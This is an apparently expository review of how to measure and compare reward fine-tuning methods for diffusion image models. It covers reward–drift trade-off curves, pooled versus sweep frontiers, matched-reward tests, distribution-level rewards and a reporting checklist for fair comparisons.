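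They first bound the gap for a base model that draws from a standard normal distribution, with the reward −(x−1)². Let T be the length of the noising process. For diffusion models that add noise without shrinking the image, the gap is at most about 1/(2T). For those that shrink the image as they add noise, the bound falls off like exp(−T²/2). Both bounds approach zero as T grows, whatever the noise scale in training. But fine-tuning in this example only moves the mean of a Gaussian, which limits how much the samplers can differ.

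Their general bound grows in proportion to η and increases with the steepness of the reward. It rests on strong conditions, one of which, as written, requires the drift of the noising process to push different images apart. The standard processes either pull them together or have no drift, so the bound doesn't cover the models in their experiments.

Sheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO on ImageReward at η = 1.2. Before training, images from the stochastic sampler scored 0.54 and those from the deterministic sampler scored 0.38. After 200 steps, the scores were 1.03 and 0.92. The gap existed before training, and training reduced it a little. The gap after 200 steps grew with the noise, from 0.08 at η = 1.0 to 0.12 at η = 1.2 and 0.14 at η = 1.5. The deterministic images were best at η = 1.2.

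In a longer run on PickScore, the stochastic sampler scored 0.09 to 0.19 points higher than the deterministic one for 1,400 steps, with no clear trend, while the gap on ImageReward shrank from 0.16 to 0.02. The model then collapsed, and PickScore fell to 18.9 with the stochastic sampler and 17.0 with the deterministic one. With MixGRPO on the larger model FLUX.1, deterministic sampling instead scored higher than the mixed sampler used in training, and the gap closed over time.

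Flow-GRPO's models with and without a KL penalty differed by only 0.1 points on PickScore. Comparing one model's reward from a training log with the other's from a deterministic evaluation could create or hide a difference that small.

### A procedure for a fair measurement

1. Choose one sampler and one number of steps for every model, including the base. A deterministic sampler with 20 to 40 steps matches ordinary use.
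2. Fix the guidance strength. If a model is meant to run without guidance, measure it both ways against the same base images. Passaro and colleagues sampled one DiffusionNFT model at a strength of 1 and the others at 4.5, so its drift includes the effect of changing the guidance.
3. Use the same prompts for all models, and keep them separate from those used for training and for choosing checkpoints. Include some prompts unrelated to the trained task.
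4. Generate the same number of images per prompt from the same seeds, and compute reward, drift and diversity on those images.
5. Generate a second set from the base model with new seeds and measure its distance from the first. This gives the size of the sampling error. Passaro and colleagues use such a floor, the distance between two halves of a large base sample, to put different feature networks on a common scale.
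6. If a value in nats is necessary, recompute the path KL of every model under one stochastic sampler. Sum it over steps and over the encoded image, state the schedule, the noise level and the number of steps, and label the result as an upper bound on the endpoint KL.

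## Drawing and comparing the curves

Once reward and drift are measured the same way for every model, each model can be plotted as a point and each method as a curve. Most papers call this curve a Pareto frontier. A point is on the Pareto frontier if no other point is at least as good on both axes and better on one. But researchers plot different kinds of points, and that choice can determine which method wins.

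### Three curves under one name

A *sweep curve* connects the final models of a coefficient sweep. It is the closest practical counterpart to the ideal frontier, where each β has a single point, but each point on the sweep curve requires a full training run.

A *checkpoint path* follows one run from the base model onwards, so a single run gives dozens of points. However, an intermediate checkpoint isn't the optimum for any particular β. It also differs from the final checkpoint of a shorter run if the learning rate falls during training.

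A *pooled frontier* collects the checkpoints of many runs and keeps only the points that no other point beats.

Suppose that two methods, A and B, each train one model with a strong penalty and one with a weak penalty. The strongly penalized runs end at a reward of 0.90, and the weakly penalized runs pass 0.90 on their way to 0.93. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Invented data: drift at a reward of 0.90 | Method A | Method B | Lower drift |
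|---|---|---|---|
| Final model, strong penalty | 100 | 120 | A |
| Checkpoint along the way, weak penalty | 130 | 90 | B |
| Better of the two (pooled) | 100 | 90 | B |

Method A does better on the sweep curve, and method B does better on the other two. The first row matters to a developer who always trains for a fixed number of steps, the second to one who saves checkpoints and stops early, and the third to one who has the resources for both runs.

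### The best of many noisy points

Pooling favours whichever method has more points. Measured drift varies with the training seed and with the images drawn for the test. Suppose two methods have the same true drift of 120 at some reward, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of 3 measurements averages 115.8, and the lowest of 20 averages 110.7, so the method with 20 measurements looks about 5 units better only because it has more of them. Checkpoints from a single run share part of their error, so the effect is smaller among them. On a two-dimensional plot, a point can be kept because of a lucky error on either axis, while the unlucky points are dropped.

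Jacq, Couairon and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*, compress an ImageNet generator into one that needs two or eight sampling steps, then fine-tune it on a reward. They train with several reward weights and draw a pooled frontier from the best combinations of reward and FID across all runs. They evaluate each 10,000-step run every 2,500 steps, so five reward weights would give 20 candidate points. Each evaluation uses 50,000 images, which keeps sampling error small, but sampling more images from one checkpoint doesn't measure how much results would vary with the training seed.

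Their sweep is also limited because even a very large reward weight λ leaves one penalty in place. The training loss is a moment-matching penalty, minus λ times the reward, plus λ/2 times a squared difference from the compressed model's predictions. Dividing the loss by λ gives the moment-matching penalty a coefficient of 1/λ, which shrinks as λ grows, but the squared difference keeps a coefficient of 1/2.

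For the competing method DRaFT, they either varied the weight of the LoRA update or fixed that weight at its best value and varied the coefficient of a squared-difference penalty. The curves therefore come from different controls, which may cover different ranges. The new method had the better frontier in every setting, most clearly for rewards computed by neural networks. One of those rewards, the Inception Score, uses the same network that FID uses for its features, so the two axes aren't independent for that reward.

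The comparison with DI++, a method for one-step generators, is less informative about fine-tuning because part of the gap between the curves existed before any reward training. The eight-step model starts at an FID of 1.26 and the one-step model at 2.65. FID here compares generated images with real ones, so an untuned model doesn't start at zero.

A pooled frontier is fairer when every method has the same number of candidates, and when points are selected on one set of prompts and seeds and then rescored on another. Also plotting the unselected points, in a lighter colour, lets readers see how much of the curve depends on a few lucky runs.

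### Gains at equal reward and at equal diversity

Two numbers can summarize the gap between checkpoint paths. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines diversity gain as the extra diversity at about the same reward, and reward gain as the extra reward at about the same DreamSim diversity. The paper uses both to test DRIFT, a training method unrelated to drift as a measure. DRIFT gives a bonus to images that differ from others for the same prompt, adds noise to the prompt's encoding, and trains on a tight cluster containing half of the generated images.

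Checkpoints from different methods rarely have exactly the same value on the matched axis, so the team picks a DRIFT checkpoint that is slightly better on that axis than the competitor's and calls the resulting gain a lower bound. This handles imperfect matching well, but it doesn't account for noise or a badly tuned competitor.

For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore, the average diversity gain was between 11% and 81%, depending on the measure. The 81% gain was in recall, the share of the base model's images that have a similar image among the tuned model's. That figure is an average over five competitors. The gain over GARDO, the strongest of them on recall, was 24%.

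Percentage gains in reward are harder to interpret than absolute differences, because they depend on where the reward's zero lies. Liu, Li and colleagues rescale rewards to run from 0 to 1. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PickScore, the base model scores 0.27, a policy-gradient run with a KL penalty scores 0.55, and DRIFT scores 0.92. DRIFT's score is 67% higher than the penalized run's, but its improvement over the base model is 129% larger.

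The penalized competitor had a KL coefficient of 0.001 in every setting, so the comparison includes only one of the paths that a sweep of coefficients would produce. Some of the others might lie closer to DRIFT's. DRIFT also takes longer per epoch to train, by 28% in one test where it generated and selected from twice as many images.

A fine-tuned model can produce more diverse images than another and still be further from the base model. In a larger test with 100 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRIFT had a DreamSim diversity of 0.63, compared with 0.47 for the penalized run. But DRIFT's images were also further from the base model's, with an FID of 22.1 against 18.1. Its higher reward may explain part of the extra distance. DRIFT would clearly win on a plot of reward against diversity, but plotting reward against distance from the base model would show a trade-off.

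### Speed is a separate result

A method can reach a given reward sooner without improving the trade-off between reward and KL. Lee and colleagues plot reward against GPU hours and, separately, against KL. In one experiment, they modified TempFlow-GRPO, a relative of Flow-GRPO that generates several continuations from the same noisy image. They moved more of these continuations to the late, low-noise steps, where the training signal is noisiest. The aesthetic score then rose faster, but the reward–KL curve stayed about the same. A similar redesign of PCPO, a policy-gradient method for diffusion models, improved both training speed and the reward–KL curve.

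For their methods that use reward gradients, they plotted transition mean drift instead of KL, because the KL is undefined for one competitor, VGG-Flow. Transition mean drift compares the means of the two models' next states. Its values can be compared within that experiment, but they can't share an axis with KL values from another.

They could not draw such a curve for GenEval because they took the competitor's reward curve from a published figure instead of rerunning the method, so they had no competitor model whose divergence they could measure. Their estimated fivefold speedup to a GenEval score of 0.97 is therefore evidence only about speed.

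Equal compute can also mean different things, such as an equal number of training prompts or an equal number of generated images. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) compares its method, LOOP, with DDPO at an equal number of training prompts. LOOP's best version generates four images per prompt, while DDPO generates one. On a test of whether objects have the right colours, this version scored 0.79 against DDPO's 0.68, averaged over three runs and ten images per prompt. The authors acknowledge that LOOP requires more sampling. The gap might be smaller at an equal number of generated images.

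LOOP has no KL penalty, which Gupta and colleagues justify partly by citing the DDPO team's finding that a penalty made no difference to final performance. But average reward doesn't measure what a penalty protects, as Flow-GRPO's GenEval runs with and without one showed. Gupta and colleagues present qualitative results on the trade-off between reward and diversity. They could also check it numerically by comparing the 45 pairs formed by the ten images for each test prompt.

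### The matched-reward test

Passaro and colleagues avoid drawing a whole curve by comparing methods at one reward. On GenEval, the procedure is:

1. Set a target, such as a score of 0.95.
2. Train every configuration with three random seeds and the same budget of 288 GPU hours per run, and test the reward every ten steps.
3. For each seed, take the first checkpoint that reaches the target. A configuration passes only if all three seeds reach it.
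4. Measure drift and diversity at those checkpoints and average over the seeds.
5. Call two configurations tied on a measure if their averages differ by no more than the larger of their two standard deviations. Otherwise the better average wins.

Taking the first checkpoint removes the freedom to pick a flattering one later.

With three seeds each and normally distributed results, the tie rule would still produce a winner in about 21% of comparisons between configurations with identical true averages and spreads, so a single win is weak evidence. Several wins across tasks and prompt sets are more convincing, although measures computed from the same images tend to be correlated.

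The next table compares methods at a GenEval score of about 0.95. Each pair of numbers gives the result on GenEval prompts, then on DrawBench prompts.

| Method | Drift (Inception features) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.302 / 0.274 |
| Flow-GRPO | 114 / 126 | 0.155 / 0.189 |
| DiffusionNFT | 144 / 159 | 0.109 / 0.143 |
| AWM | 159 / 184 | 0.095 / 0.132 |
| RAM, KL coefficient 0.01 | 133 / 145 | 0.163 / 0.193 |
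| RAM, KL coefficient 0.03 | 113 / 122 | 0.184 / 0.214 |

AWM and DiffusionNFT moved furthest from the base model and lost about two-thirds of its diversity on GenEval prompts. In their standard forms, neither is anchored to the frozen base model. AWM's anchor moves with the model being trained, and DiffusionNFT's loss has no KL term. Flow-GRPO and RAM both pull the trained model towards the frozen base model. This pattern is consistent with a fixed reference limiting total drift, but the methods differ in too many other ways for this table to establish that.

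RAM's result depends heavily on its coefficient. At 0.01, it drifts further than Flow-GRPO, but at 0.03 it matches Flow-GRPO's drift and has more diversity. A comparison using only RAM's default setting would have ranked the two methods differently on drift.

The comparison across methods is weaker than the comparison within RAM:

- **Single runs.** Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT and AWM each have one checkpoint. The standard deviation of RAM's drift at a coefficient of 0.01 was 16 across seeds. If the other methods vary as much, the 15-point gap between AWM and DiffusionNFT could easily be chance.
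- **Different stopping rules.** Flow-GRPO's model is a released checkpoint, which may have trained well past the point where it first reached 0.95. That would make its drift look worse than the rule intends.
- **Imperfect matching.** The full results list DiffusionNFT at 0.96. The method of Lee and colleagues jumped from 0.94 to 0.97 between checkpoints, so Passaro and colleagues tested it at 0.94. For RAM at a coefficient of 0.02, going from 0.95 to 0.96 added only 3 points of drift, so a mismatch of this size probably doesn't explain DiffusionNFT's 144.
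- **Different guidance.** The table leaves out the DiffusionNFT model trained on several rewards, because its drift of 145 and 175 includes the effect of a different guidance strength.
- **Unequal tuning and compute.** Passaro and colleagues swept RAM's coefficient but ran DiffusionNFT and AWM once each, largely at default settings. The equal budget applies to RAM and their own method. The published speedups of the other methods over Flow-GRPO come from separate papers.

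### Distribution-level rewards

A coefficient sweep of RAM eventually stops helping, because runs with a stronger penalty no longer reach the target. Passaro and colleagues try to go further with distributional functional rewards (DFR), which add a second penalty on the images themselves:

$$\max_p\;\;\mathbb{E}_p[r]-\lambda\,\mathcal R(p)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\mathcal R$ measures some property of the whole distribution, such as its distance from the base model's. Training needs a score for each image, so the method asks how $\mathcal R$ would change if the model made one particular image slightly more often. The negative of that rate of change, called the first variation, becomes an extra reward. When $\mathcal R$ is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the extra reward for image *x* is

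$$r_{\text{MMD}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\|x-x'\|^b-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{base}}}\|x-y\|^b$$

The first term favours images that differ from the model's other images for the prompt. The second favours images close to the base model's.

The earlier base model makes half photographs and half paintings. Suppose the distance is 1 between styles and 0 within a style. If the tuned model makes 90% photographs, the bonus is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for a painting and 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 for a photograph. This pushes the model back towards paintings, and the bonus disappears once the split is even again.

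In training, Passaro and colleagues estimate the first average from the 24 images in a group and the second from eight base-model images for the same prompt. They add the result, multiplied by λ, to the image's advantage. No gradient passes through the measure, so the approach works with any method that accepts a numerical reward. They test three versions on top of RAM:

- DFR-MMD uses the formula above, with b = 1.75, on encoded images. It needs no image-recognition network.
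- DFR-FD uses the Fréchet distance, with features from three recognition networks.
- DFR-DS rewards DreamSim distance from the other images in the group. It has no term that pulls towards the base model.

DFR-DS lacks DFR-MMD's pull towards the base model, which matters when the base model favours one style. If the base and tuned models both make 80% photographs and 20% paintings, DFR-MMD gives neither style a bonus. DFR-DS still gives paintings the larger bonus, so it pushes the tuned model towards more variety than the base model had.

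DFR can't raise the ideal reward–KL frontier, but it can improve a measure other than KL, such as diversity, or bring an imperfectly trained model closer to the frontier.

At a GenEval score of 0.95, the three versions improve on the best RAM setting mainly in diversity. On GenEval prompts, their diversities are 0.199 to 0.218, compared with 0.184 for RAM at a coefficient of 0.03. Their drifts of 111 to 115 all tie with RAM's 113.

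The gap is wider at 0.96, where RAM's only passing setting had a drift of 120 and a diversity of 0.174. The DFR versions had drifts of 111 to 114 and diversities of 0.193 to 0.225, up to 29% higher than RAM's. On text rendering at 0.96, DFR-DS had the same drift as RAM at a coefficient of 0.05 (about 136), with 17% more diversity. DFR-MMD and DFR-FD lowered drift to 125 and 121.

DFR-FD's lower drift depends partly on the rule that all three seeds must pass. On text rendering, RAM at a coefficient of 0.06 failed because one seed did not reach 0.96, but its average drift was 122, almost the same as DFR-FD's. The failed seed is counted at its peak, which slightly favours RAM. RAM's diversity was 0.192, against 0.213 for DFR-FD. The gain in diversity therefore looks more secure than the gain in drift, which a slightly longer or luckier RAM run might have matched.

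The choice of measure also affects how much weight the results deserve. DFR-DS trains on one branch of DreamSim, and the main comparison uses another. The two branches use different networks, so the comparison passes the authors' rule against related measures, but both are designed to match human judgements of similarity. DFR-MMD is the most independent test because it uses no recognition network. At 0.95, its diversity on GenEval prompts was 0.200 ± 0.015 against RAM's 0.184 ± 0.006, the smallest margin that counts as a win under the tie rule. The win was clearer at 0.96, with 0.196 ± 0.011 against 0.174 ± 0.006.

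DFR adds little computation. DFR-MMD took 7% longer to reach 0.95 than RAM at a coefficient of 0.03. But DFR has a second coefficient, λ, which was 0.55 on GenEval and 1.5 on text rendering, and the authors say users must tune it together with β. A full count of DFR's computation would include those tuning runs.

### Curves that cross or never meet

If one method is better below a reward of 0.90 and another is better above it, neither has the better curve overall. The useful result is the crossing point, with an estimate of its uncertainty. Averaging over the whole curve hides that point, and which method comes out ahead then depends on the range averaged.

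Other pairs of curves have no reward level in common, so their diversity can't be compared at equal reward. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, CADS, a sampling method that adds noise to the prompt's encoding, had a DreamSim diversity of 0.78 against DRIFT's 0.57. But CADS's reward was 0.23, below the base model's 0.27, while DRIFT's reached 0.92, so neither method was better on both measures.

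Developers can often create an overlap between curves by saving earlier checkpoints or blending a tuned model with its base model at sampling time. Extending a fitted curve past its last point is much riskier, because training may collapse there.

Between two measured points, a straight line is a reasonable estimate, but a smooth curve drawn above it is a guess. A coin-flip mixture of the two models does at least as well as the line on reward and KL, as on the ideal frontier. Passaro and colleagues show that the Fréchet distance and MMD are also convex, while the mixture's DreamSim diversity is at least the average of the two models'.

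### Unequal tuning

A method's inventors usually know which of its settings matter and have tried many of them. If they run a competitor only at its default settings, they get just one point on its possible curve. The fairest comparison gives each method the same total tuning budget, including failed runs, and tunes each with the best procedure known for it.

When there isn't enough compute to sweep both methods in detail, a small sweep of the competitor's most important coefficient is better than a detailed sweep of the new method alone. For a KL-penalized competitor, three well-spaced values of β would show whether the new method beats the penalty or only one setting of it. Values of β copied from another paper need to be converted first.

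### When the reward axis shows only a proxy

Methods with the same GenEval score can still produce images of very different quality, because GenEval is only a proxy. In the comparison above, Flow-GRPO and AWM both scored 0.95 on GenEval, but their ImageReward scores on DrawBench were 1.01 and 0.57, compared with 0.86 for the base model. ImageReward is also a proxy, but a gap this large is a reason to look at the images.

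If the aim is better images, the vertical axis should show human ratings or another direct measure of quality. Rating every checkpoint is expensive, but rating a few matched ones per method is feasible. Raters should see several images per prompt at once, as in the user study by Jena and colleagues, because a single image can't show a loss of diversity.

A curve of gold reward against drift may rise and then fall. If it does, each method's best point matters more than its drift at a fixed proxy score. That point should be chosen with one set of ratings and evaluated with another. If the same ratings are used for both, a method with more rated checkpoints is more likely to have one that scores well by chance.

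### Reporting checklist

- State whether each point is a final model, a checkpoint or a survivor from a pool. Give the number of runs and candidate points per method, and show the points that lost.
- Name the setting that changes along each curve, its range, and what it multiplies. Convert reward weights to KL coefficients where possible.
- Fix the target reward before looking at drift or diversity. Report how often the reward was tested and the exact reward of each selected checkpoint.
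- Give results for every seed, including failed and collapsed runs. State the rule for calling a tie.
- Report GPU hours, the number of generated images, and the number of tuning runs for each method.
- Choose checkpoints on one set of prompts and seeds, and report results on another.
- List the networks used in the training reward next to those used in the measures, and mark any that are related.
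- Say whether each competitor is a released model, a new run or a curve copied from a figure. Give its sampler and guidance strength.
- Plot drift and diversity separately, in absolute units, with the base model marked.
- Include human ratings for at least one matched pair of checkpoints if the conclusion is about image quality.
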